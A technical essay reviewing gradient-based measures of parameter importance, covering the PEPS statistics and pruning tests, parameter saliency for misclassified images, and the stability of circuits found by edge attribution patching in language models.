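- The inputs must represent the training data. The average gradient for one class is usually not zero, even if the average over all classes is. In the example, the "yes" inputs alone have a variance of 0, but a mean squared gradient of 0.04.
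- The predicted probabilities must roughly match the actual frequencies. The exact Fisher information uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions, while the empirical version uses the labels in the dataset.
- The radius must be small. Further from the trained values, the average gradient is no longer near zero and curvature adds to the variance.

If the first two conditions are in doubt, the mean squared gradient is a safer choice than the variance. It requires no extra computation because the variance formula already includes it.

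### Rescaling a layer changes the scores

Multiplying a ReLU's input by any positive $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. Multiplying a layer's weights and biases by $c$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $c$ therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. But a step of a given size in the first layer then has $1/c$ of its former effect, so that layer's gradients are divided by $c$ and their variance by $c^2$. The variance of the gradients for the next layer's weights is multiplied by $c^2$.

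In the small network $F = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$ with inputs 1 and 3, the weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same function. With the parameters fixed, the gradient variances are (1, 1) for the first pair and (0.01, 100) for the second. Ranking by variance would therefore place the two weights equally in the first pair but rank $w_2$ far higher in the second.

The cosines ignore the size of the gradients, but the scale of the weights can still distort them because the radius is fixed. If each weight moves by up to 0.5 in either direction, $w_2$ stays positive when it starts at 1, and the consistency of $w_1$ is 1. When $w_2$ starts at 0.1, it ranges from −0.4 to 0.6. It is negative 40% of the time, which flips the gradient of $w_1$ and lowers the consistency of $w_1$ to 0.2.

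Networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNets, are even easier to rescale because the next layer doesn't have to change. Batch normalisation divides a filter's outputs by their standard deviation, so multiplying the filter's weights by $c$ has practically no effect on the normalised outputs once the standard deviation has adjusted. The filter's gradients still shrink by a factor of $c$.

Payne and colleagues find that the histogram of the mean gradient resembles a Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. Differences in scale probably explain this shape too, since one would expect heavy tails from pooling weights whose gradients have very different sizes. The paper argues that the shape follows from averaging normally distributed gradients, but an average of normal values is itself normal.

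In their pruning tests, Payne and colleagues leave the final output layer intact and remove the same proportion of parameters from each of the other layers, so they never compare weights from different layers. This only partly helps, because the same rescaling works for a single neuron if its incoming weights are multiplied by $c$ and its outgoing weights are divided by $c$. Even two weights in the same layer are therefore not strictly comparable.

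One correction is to multiply each variance by the square of its weight and to make each perturbation proportional to the size of the weight. In the example, the corrected variances are (1, 1) for both versions. The corrected score is the variance of $w\,\partial F/\partial w$, which is the equivalent of gradient times input for weights. However, a weight of exactly zero is never perturbed and always scores zero, no matter how much changing it would affect the output.

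## Do the statistics find the parameters that matter?

One can test a parameter score by setting the highest-scoring parameters to zero and measuring how well the network still works. This is a form of pruning, which engineers normally use to make networks smaller. Payne and colleagues pruned networks by each of their four PEPS statistics and report that each gave significantly different results from random pruning. They did not compare the statistics with the scores engineers normally use for pruning.

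### The pruning experiments

Payne and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used a pretrained ResNet-34 for ImageNet. They scored every weight and bias using 32 inputs and 32 parameter settings, at three locality radii, then removed the highest-scoring ones in equal proportion from every layer except the last. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of images given a label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of a class's images that receive its label), and averaged it over 10 repetitions.

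If F1 falls faster than under random pruning, the high scores belong to important parameters. If it falls more slowly, they belong to unimportant ones. The overall pattern was the same on both datasets:

| Statistic | What the highest scores marked |
|---|---|
| Mean gradient | Important parameters at all three radii |
| Gradient variance | Important parameters at all three radii |
| Stability | Important parameters at a large radius, unimportant ones at a small radius |
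| Consistency | Apparently useful only at large radii |

More sample points generally made the scores more accurate.

The result for consistency arises because most gradients keep their sign at a small radius. Most weights therefore have a consistency close to 1, so their ranking by consistency is almost arbitrary.

The reversal for stability is a practical problem because someone who doesn't know whether a radius counts as large can't tell which end of the ranking to keep. There is also little reason to expect stability to predict the damage from pruning, since it depends on where the loss is lowest and not on how steeply the loss rises from there. Suppose two weights both have a trained value of 1, with losses of $(w-1)^2$ and $100(w-1)^2$. If each moves alone, both have a stability of 1, but setting the first to zero raises the loss by 1 and setting the second to zero raises it by 100.

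Payne and colleagues assume, but have not yet tested, that multiplying the scores by −1 would reverse the results. This is plausible for variance, which is never negative, but not for the mean gradient. If three weights have mean gradients of 5, 0.1 and −5, pruning from the highest score down removes the weight with gradient 5 first, or the one with −5 first if the scores are multiplied by −1. Both are sensitive weights, and the one that hardly matters comes second either way. Finding unimportant weights requires sorting by absolute value.

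The ImageNet repetitions used a pretrained network, so their confidence intervals cover the random choice of sample points and of parameters to prune. They don't show whether the results would hold for a retrained network.

### Better than random is a low bar

The usual baseline for pruning is weight magnitude, which removes the smallest weights first. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) describes it as still the basis of the state of the art for the largest models, where retraining is too expensive. Removing a weight $w_i$ changes it by $-w_i$, so the Fisher approximation for small changes gives

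$$\text{shift in the predictions} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,w_i^2\,I_i$$

where $I_i$ is the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information. Gradient variance approximates $I_i$ if it comes from the loss of a well-trained network at a small radius. It therefore supplies one of the two factors, and magnitude supplies the other.

For example, a weight of 0.01 with a gradient variance of 4 has a predicted shift of 0.0002, while a weight of 1 with a variance of 0.04 has a predicted shift of 0.02. Removing the second weight therefore has a predicted effect 100 times larger, even though its variance is 100 times smaller. The approximation is only rough for large weights. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* makes a corresponding point about magnitude, which it calls "the correct geometric measure evaluated in the wrong metric".

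Other papers have combined the size of the weights with the size of the gradient. *SInGE* (2022) considers multiplying the two, because a neuron with a small gradient can still contribute strongly if its weights are large. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) squares an estimate of how much the loss changes when a neuron is removed, and interprets the result both as a gradient variance and as a diagonal of the Fisher information. The PEPS variance is thus closely related to an established pruning criterion, but leaves out the size of the weight. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) also leaves it out, scoring parts of language models by the mean squared gradient alone. PEPS adds the sampling of parameter settings, and pruning by the same statistics at a radius of zero would show whether the sampling helps.

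*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) averages absolute gradients because the plain mean tends to zero. If Payne and colleagues differentiated the loss, a mean gradient estimated from 32 images at a small radius would also be mostly sampling error. Ranking weights by this error could still pick out important ones. Suppose two weights have true mean gradients of zero, but variances of 4 and 0.04 across images. Their estimated means will typically be about 0.35 and 0.035 in size, so the weight with the higher variance will usually lie nearer one end of the ranking. The mean gradient may therefore work partly as a noisy version of gradient variance.

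The 2016 paper also compared gradients and activations with their product, the Taylor criterion, which estimates the effect of removing a neuron. Across all neurons, both gradients and activations rose with the criterion. Among the 10% of neurons with the lowest criterion, activations tracked it much more closely than gradients did. A score based only on gradients may therefore be better at finding neurons to keep than neurons to remove.

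Gradient-based scores can also resemble weight magnitude more than their formulas suggest. *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) compared how different criteria rank convolutional filters. One version of the Taylor criterion agreed strongly with filter size, but not very closely with another version that differs only in the norm it uses. Correlating the PEPS scores with weight size would show whether they add information beyond it.

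*ExPLAIND* (2025), which attributes a model's behaviour to its parameters, data and training process, uses a more demanding test. It prunes between 70% and 99% of the weights, using either its own parameter scores or an established magnitude method. The two methods reached comparable accuracy, and pruning by *ExPLAIND*'s scores kept the predictions closer to the original network's. However, the magnitude method retrained the network after each round, which can itself move predictions away from the original, so the comparison of predictions may favour *ExPLAIND*'s scores.

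### Removing one class

If the sampled inputs all come from one class, the scores should show which parameters matter for that class. Payne and colleagues used such scores to prune the CIFAR-10 network, which reduced the targeted class's F1 score to zero while the overall F1 score stayed near 0.60. They call this a "resounding success" and suggest using the method to make networks unlearn a class for privacy or security.

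If the overall score is the average over ten classes, the other nine average 0.67. A perfect classifier that only stopped using one label, and spread that class's images evenly over the other nine, would score 0.85 overall. Some of the gap may come from the network's errors before pruning, and the rest is damage to the other classes. Payne and colleagues also chose to show these two experiments because they were the most selective.

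The F1 score for a class can be zero even if the network still contains all the information it learned about that class. Lowering the bias of the class's output until the network never predicts it gives the same score and leaves every other parameter unchanged. For privacy, it matters whether someone could recover the class, for example by briefly retraining the pruned network on a few images from that class.

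### Trained and untrained networks

Payne and colleagues also plotted histograms of the four statistics for trained and randomly initialised ResNet-18s. They used CIFAR-10 and three other small-image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothes) and SVHN (house numbers). They computed each score from 10 inputs and 20 parameter settings, at radii of 1 and 10,000.

They conclude that the distributions of all four statistics depend strongly on training, but the results they describe are more mixed. Consistency clearly separated trained from untrained networks at both radii. Stability showed some dependence on training for CIFAR-10 at radius 1 and no other clear trend. Many extreme values made the variance histograms at radius 10,000 difficult to judge, even with values beyond the 0.9 quantile left out.

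Sampling error could account for part of the width of the stability histograms. If a weight's gradient has the same sign for every input and parameter setting, its true stability is zero, because upward and downward moves cancel. With 20 parameter settings, the estimate of that stability has a standard error of 0.22. If training changes how often gradients agree in sign across inputs, the width of the histogram will change even when every weight's true stability is zero.

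Payne and colleagues say the variance histograms resemble a gamma distribution, and argue that this follows from summing the squares of normally distributed gradients. That argument works for independent gradients of equal scale, but the gradients within a filter can differ greatly in scale. Payne and colleagues did not fit any distributions to the data, which they would need to do before using the histograms for statistical tests.

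### Finding the filters behind a mistake

PEPS scores a parameter over many inputs. Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, instead look for the filters responsible for a single misclassified image. Their method, parameter saliency, takes the absolute gradient of the loss for each parameter at its trained value and averages it over each filter. It then standardises the result:

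$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right|, \qquad \hat{s}_k = \frac{\bar{s}_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the set of parameters in filter $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\bar{s}_k$ over a validation set.

Standardisation picks out filters that are unusually sensitive for this image. Suppose one filter scores 0.9 for the image, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another scores 0.05, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Their standardised scores are −0.5 and 3, so the second filter ranks higher despite its much smaller gradient. Standardisation also solves the rescaling problem, because multiplying a filter's gradients by a constant scales $\bar{s}_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ by the same factor.

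Levin and colleagues tested the method on all the ImageNet validation images that a ResNet-50 misclassified:

- Setting the 100 most salient filters to zero lowered the confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, against about 7% for random filters. The least salient filters had no effect.
- Confidence in the correct class rose most after removing about 20 salient filters. Removing about 30 corrected the most images, 12%.
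- They also updated a few filters with one step of gradient descent on a single image. Updating the 150 most salient filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many images as updating the whole network.

The last result is less surprising than it looks, because a small gradient step of fixed length lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the length of the gradient over the updated filters. Choosing filters with unusually large gradients therefore helps to correct the image almost by construction. Levin and colleagues call this part a sanity check.

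A better test is whether the same update also corrects other images. This test used the 10 misclassified images with the most similar saliency profiles in a separate dataset, ImageNet-v2, none of which were used in the update. Tuning the salient filters corrected these images significantly more often than tuning random or least salient filters. This supports the claim that the images share a cause of error.

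The word "responsible" is still too strong. For correctly classified images, removing the salient filters lowers confidence in the correct class. The method finds filters that a prediction is unusually sensitive to, and these are not necessarily faulty.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, applied parameter saliency to images altered to fool a network. Different attack algorithms affected different parts of the network, even on average over thousands of images. Some of the difference may reflect how far each attack pushes the network towards a wrong answer, since some attacks maximise the loss and others aim only for the smallest image change that alters the label.

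### Noise in the image and small changes to the parameters

Levin and colleagues tested whether input noise changes parameter saliency by computing a SmoothGrad version, which averages parameter gradients over noisy copies of the image. For an image of a great white shark that the network labelled "killer whale", they compared the saliency profiles and mapped the pixels that made the ten most salient filters stand out.

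With up to 10% noise, the results were very similar to the original, and the network still made the same mistake. As the noise increased, the sky mattered less and a seal in the picture mattered more. At 50%, the network chose labels such as "mongoose" and "plane", and the highlighted pixels no longer matched. This last change is legitimate, because the method was then explaining different mistakes.

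The check covers one image, and it compares averages. The average profile of the noisy copies can resemble the original even if their individual profiles differ greatly. Measuring perturbation stability would require comparing the original profile with each noisy one, over many images.

In another test, Levin and colleagues searched for the parameter change within a distance of 0.0001 that raised or lowered the loss most, and used how much each parameter changed as its saliency. On 100 random images, these profiles had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, and 95% of the top 100 filters were the same. The agreement weakened as the permitted distance grew. A single step of this search reproduces the original profile exactly, so the result mainly shows that the gradient's direction hardly changes within such a small radius.

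### The extreme-value critique

Wang and Sato (2023), in *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory*, object to the standardisation. Ranking filters by $\hat{s}_k$ is equivalent to ranking them by how improbable their gradients are only if the gradients of every filter follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, the same score can correspond to different probabilities. For example, a value at least three standard deviations above the mean has a probability of 0.13% under a normal distribution and 1.8% under an exponential one, which is about 14 times as high.

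Wang and Sato instead estimate the probability directly with the peaks-over-threshold (POT) method, which statisticians use for rare events such as floods. For each filter, they set a threshold that 10% of the validation images exceed, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those images exceed it. If only 5% of those images exceed the threshold by more than a new image does, the new image's estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The filters with the lowest probabilities rank highest.

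On ImageNet, the two methods performed almost equally. When Wang and Sato removed 50 filters chosen by either method, confidence in the wrong class fell by about 25%. In the one-step update test, a simpler method that chose filters with large gradients from the last group of layers beat both by 5 to 10% on every metric. This shows why beating random filters is not enough.

The results changed for a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. Tuning only the last group of layers had almost no effect. POT lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 6%, while the original method lowered it by only 2%. The result was similar on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

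Wang and Sato attribute the difference to a bias towards late layers. The table below uses their filter counts to compare where the top-ranked filters lie with where all the filters lie.

| Group of layers | ResNet-50: all filters | Original top 25, ImageNet | POT top 25, ImageNet | ResNet-18: all filters | Original top 20, SVHN | POT top 20, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first) | 0.3% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 7.5% |
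| 2 | 5.1% | 0.6% | 24.8% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 13.5% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 31.0% |
| 5 (last) | 40.6% | 73.6% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 96.0% | 40.0% |

The original method clearly favours the last group. POT also favours one group on ImageNet, where it picks filters from the second group about five times as often as random selection would. Neither pattern is necessarily wrong, because the filters that cause mistakes may not be spread evenly across the groups.

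Their explanation for the bias towards late layers is incomplete. They suspect the division by $\sigma_k$, which is smaller in those layers. But standardised scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the validation set for every filter, so a difference in scale cannot favour any layer. The bias could come from a difference in the shape of the distributions or from a real tendency for mistakes to involve late layers.

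The bias also weakens the pruning test by Levin and colleagues. They drew random filters from the whole network, while the salient filters probably came mostly from late layers, so part of the salient filters' advantage may come from their layers rather than their saliency. Drawing the random filters from the same layers as the salient ones would separate the two effects.

### How stable are importance rankings?

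Recent work on pruning often examines whether importance scores stay the same when the data or the model changes. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) reports that random parameter updates and the order of the data have a negligible effect on the scores of highly important units but a substantial effect on those of less important units. It proposes measuring stability as the average, over repeated computations, of a unit's rank minus its mean rank. As printed, that formula always gives zero. If a unit ranks 3rd, 5th and 10th, its mean rank is 6 and the differences are −3, −1 and 4, which sum to zero. Averaging the absolute differences would give 2.67, which is presumably the intended kind of measure, but a higher "stability" score would then mean a less stable unit.

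*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* compares weight rankings before and after pruning and finds that both the most and the least important weights tend to keep their places. The two papers therefore agree about the top of the ranking but may not agree about the bottom. However, they measure different things, since the pruning paper changes the model and the other repeats the computation.

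*Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network that models atoms and molecules was reduced from 256 to 128 channels and retrained. Afterward, the remaining channels' scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their earlier values, and 14 of the top 16 channels were still in the top 16, compared with 2 expected by chance. The paper presents this as evidence that the original choice of channels was reliable. But the comparison leaves out the removed channels, so it can't show whether any of them would have become important. Retraining also started from the pruned network, which makes this a weaker test than training again from a new random seed.

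Some papers assume stability or test it only indirectly. *PALS* (2026) computes its scores from 128 text samples and acknowledges that it ran no formal test with other samples. It argues that the scores should be stable because the samples contain about 262,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but tokens from the same text are not independent. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) did repeat its experiments, with three sets of calibration images and three model initialisations, and found consistent results.

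That test measures the accuracy of the pruned networks, which can be stable even when the filter rankings are not. If two filters do the same job, one run may remove the first and another run the second, with the same accuracy both times. This makes no difference to someone who only wants a smaller network, but someone who uses the scores to explain which filters matter would get contradictory results from the two runs.

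## How variable are gradient attributions to the internal parts of language models?

Researchers who study language models usually attribute a behaviour to the connections between components rather than to filters or single weights, and gradients make this computationally practical. But the attributions vary a lot from prompt to prompt, and the selected connections can change with the sample of prompts or the method's settings.

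### Circuits and activation patching

Today's language models are built on transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between word positions, while MLPs process each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. Each edge carries an activation, which changes with every prompt, rather than a weight. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges that is supposed to account for one behaviour.

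Activation patching measures an edge's importance by intervening on it. It needs a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", and a corrupted one, such as "The books on the table". The metric $L$ could be the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. One runs the model on the clean prompt, but replaces the activation on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt:

$$S(e) = L(\text{clean, with } e \text{ corrupted}) - L(\text{clean})$$

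This score is exact for a given pair of prompts. But every edge needs its own forward pass, so scoring all the edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million passes.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the intervention with a linear approximation. If $a$ is the activation on an edge, its edge attribution patching (EAP) score is

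$$\text{EAP}(e) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges for one pair of prompts. Apart from the sign, each score is gradient times input with the corrupted activation as the baseline. The method averages the scores over many pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

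Like the plain gradient, EAP misses an effect where the metric is saturated. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over $m$ inputs $x^{(k)}$ between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(e) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x^{(k)}}$$

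Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between EAP and exact patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) on a small model that completes Python documentation. On two of three tasks, EAP still recovered circuits found by hand better than an older method based on exact patching. The leading error of a linear approximation comes from curvature, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to correct it. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by the linear approximation, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves the head up to 12th.

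### How much edge scores vary between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much of the variation in these scores comes from the model and how much from the approximation. They computed exact edge effects for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, and on indirect object identification (IOI), where it has to name the person who receives something. Across prompts, the coefficient of variation was typically about 0.5 for an edge's exact effect and often above 1 for its EAP score.

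The exact effects contain no approximation, so their variation is real, in that the same edge matters more for some prompts than for others. Méloux and colleagues attribute the rest to noise that EAP adds on top. If $\epsilon$ is the error of EAP for a given prompt, the variances are related by

$$\text{Var}(\text{EAP}) = \text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(\epsilon) + 2\,\text{Cov}(S, \epsilon)$$

If the error in EAP were noise independent of the exact effect, their covariance would be zero and EAP scores would have a larger variance than the exact effects. But the reported EAP scores generally have both a smaller standard deviation and a smaller mean. Their coefficient of variation is higher because the mean shrinks proportionally more than the standard deviation. For example, an exact effect with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a coefficient of 0.5. An EAP score with a mean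 of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.036 has a coefficient of 1.2, though it fluctuates less in absolute terms. The smaller standard deviation means that the error must be negatively correlated with the exact effect, so it is misleading to call the error "noise".

EAP also gives the same score every time for the same pair of prompts. Averaging over more prompts makes the mean EAP score more precise but doesn't remove the average error. Méloux and colleagues leave a full decomposition of the variance to future work. They have both kinds of score for GPT-2 small, so calculating the variance of the difference between the two would be a good start.

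A circuit depends on scores averaged over prompts, though, and averaging reduces this variation, as it does for SmoothGrad. Over 100 independent prompts, the mean of a score with a coefficient of variation of 1 has a relative standard error of 10%. That is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a negligible one, but not to rank two edges near the cutoff. Since each edge is either kept or dropped, these small errors change which edges end up in the circuit.

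### Circuits from resampled prompts

To measure those changes, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They added a third task, subject–verb agreement. They varied the prompts by using new datasets, paraphrases, and 100 bootstrap resamples, which draw prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

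The paraphrase test did not include subject–verb agreement, so its averages cover five combinations of model and task, while those of the other two tests cover eight. The table also gives averages over the five combinations shared by all three tests.

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard, all | Jaccard, common five | Circuit error, all | Circuit error, common five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
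| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

On the common five, paraphrases have almost the same circuit error as new datasets, so their apparent twofold advantage comes from the missing task.

The low bootstrap overlap is harder to explain. A bootstrap resample imitates drawing a new dataset, so the two tests should give similar results if the datasets are of equal size. Yet for IOI on Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error is 0.66 with bootstrapping and 0.15 with new datasets. The two experiments probably also differ in some other way, such as the number or source of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the prompts than to sampling noise, but we can't conclude this from the comparison until we know why the results differ.

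Bootstrapping is still a useful check within one dataset. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. Only one of their eight combinations of task and model passes: subject–verb agreement on GPT-2 small, which scores 1.00 with a circuit of a single edge. The next best score is 0.69. All of these circuits come from one trained copy of each model, so consistency across retrained copies would be a further test.

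### Changing the settings

The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. Méloux and colleagues found circuits for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model with seven combinations of settings and compared each with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap, 0.086, came from changing both how to average scores over prompts and whether to replace activations with their corrupted values or with an average.

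That circuit has 10 edges and the median circuit has 28, so an index of 0.086 means that they share three. Even if the median circuit had contained all 10 edges, the index would have been only 0.36. Changing only the replacement activations gives a 16-edge circuit with an index of 0.571, which means that the median circuit contains all 16 edges. The large disagreement therefore appears only when the median over prompts replaces the sum.

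Some of these circuits may also be too small to affect the model's output. For IOI on the same model, five settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with a circuit error of 0.69. Their output distributions are also equally far from the full model's, to two digits. This is probably because so few edges respond to the clean prompt that the model mostly gives its answer to the corrupted one, whichever edges the circuit contains. If so, the low overlap is weak evidence about whether the model has several competing mechanisms.

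The choice of edges is far from random, however. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, 330 circuits found with different settings and prompts together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. Four edges appear in more than 80% of the circuits, according to the published list of frequencies, although the number given in the accompanying text is seven. On one model and one task, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports an instability of 0.27 for circuits found under different analytic choices, against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

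### The Jaccard index in small circuits

The Jaccard index is highly sensitive to differences between small circuits, because replacing an edge with a different one reduces the overlap and enlarges the union.

| Edges in each circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 98 | 0.96 |

Two 7-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard similarity of 0.556, close to the bootstrap average of 0.561. This is strong agreement, since two random 7-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share 0.0015 edges on average. But two circuits of equal size with fewer than nine edges can reach 0.8 only if they are identical, so a threshold of 0.8 is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones.

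Differences in size also lower the Jaccard index. A 7-edge circuit that lies entirely within a 14-edge circuit scores 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies within the larger one. For IOI, circuits from different random seeds had a median Jaccard index of 0.53 but a containment of 0.93. Two circuits would have roughly these scores if one were 1.7 times as large as the other and contained nearly all of it. The Jaccard index was 205 times its expected value for random circuits of the same sizes.

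Whether a changed edge matters depends on how the circuit is used. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to derive steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When the examples changed, the circuits in Gemma-2-2B had a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, because they average over many features. But a single edge can be essential. On subject–verb agreement, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found an EAP circuit that overlapped heavily with the one from exact patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked an edge from the input to the first MLP.

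*Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to guarantee stability in advance. It repeats the circuit search on random subsets of the dataset and abstains on components where the results are not clear enough. The remaining circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. The guarantee does not cover a change of method.

### Conductance in place of integrated gradients

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG weights its gradients. EAP-IG averages them with equal weight for every step along the path, even if the activation changes little in some steps and a lot in others. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in activation during that step, which extends the conductance formula from neurons to edges. It takes about as much computation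 as EAP-IG.

For example, suppose an output is $a_1^2 + 0.8a_2$, and the activations are $a_1 = t^2$ and $a_2 = t$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Patching $a_1$ back to zero changes the output by 1, and patching $a_2$ back to zero changes it by 0.8. With many steps, CEAP returns exactly these values. EAP-IG returns 0.67 for $a_1$ and 0.8 for $a_2$, so it ranks $a_2$ above $a_1$, which is the wrong order.

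Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always orders the branches of such a sum correctly and that integrated gradients can order them incorrectly. The theorem does not extend to products, which are common in transformers because attention multiplies activations. If the output is $a_1a_2$ and both activations rise evenly from 0 to 1, patching either one changes the output by 1, but both methods give each activation a score of 0.5.

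To test stability, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other more than EAP-IG's or about as much. CEAP's circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's, so CEAP did not gain stability by choosing irrelevant edges.

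These overlaps are not comparable with the 0.561 from bootstrapping, because Wu and colleagues analysed each prompt template separately, which removes an important source of variation.

### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair of circuits. The prompts came from templates, which are sentence patterns with gaps for names, nouns or numbers. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

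An average over templates can therefore combine edges that the model never uses all at once. Suppose edge A has an effect of 1 in the first template and none in the second, and edge B has an effect of 0.9 in the second and none in the first. With equal numbers of prompts, A's average is 0.5 and B's is 0.45. If the second template makes up 55% of the sample, A's average falls to 0.45 and B's rises to 0.495, so their order reverses even though their effects within each template are the same. Bootstrapping a dataset that mixes templates also changes their proportions, which may account for part of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured.

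The near-zero overlap between templates can be reconciled with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases if each paraphrased dataset contained a similar mix of wordings. The averages would then be similar even if the circuits for single prompts were not. Wu and colleagues, however, cite the work of Méloux and colleagues as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits.

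Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, which covers small models and a few simple tasks. But it is a good reason to test a circuit on templates that weren't used to find it, especially before using the circuit to change a model's behaviour. They also tried models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping these would reuse one circuit across templates. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the increase may only reflect the smaller number of components available.

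### Why unfaithfulness scores jump

A circuit's quality can also appear to vary between prompts. If $Q$ is the change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt for the full model, and $Q'$ is the change when only the circuit responds, unfaithfulness is

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q'}{Q}\right|$$

A perfect circuit scores 0. In one example from Wu and colleagues, most prompts had low scores but one reached about 20, even though each prompt had its own circuit.

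Most of this comes from the denominator, the change in the full model's metric. If the full model's metric changes by 0.5 and the circuit's by 0.4, the gap is 0.1 and unfaithfulness is 0.2. If they change by 0.005 and 0.105, the gap is still 0.1, but unfaithfulness is 20. The extreme scores came from prompts on which the full model's behaviour hardly changed, although the gap itself tended to be larger on prompts where the behaviour changed a lot.

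Wu and colleagues add a second reason, which they call selective contribution scaling. When the behaviour is stronger, the most important edges gain more than the rest. Suppose three edges contribute 8, 1 and 1 on one prompt and 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on another. A circuit that contains only the first edge misses 20% of the behaviour on the first prompt and 50% on the second, even though it misses a larger amount on the first (2 versus 1). They call the variation "largely benign", which is fair for the extreme scores. But the circuit in this example explains a smaller share of the second prompt's behaviour, and the metric correctly reflects this.

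Reporting the gap alongside the ratio would keep near-zero denominators from dominating the result. Averages also have sampling error. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much two measurements of the same circuit's faithfulness can differ when only the test prompts change. With 200 prompts, the difference could reach between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points on sequence-completion tasks, so smaller differences between circuits on those tasks are weak evidence that one is more faithful.

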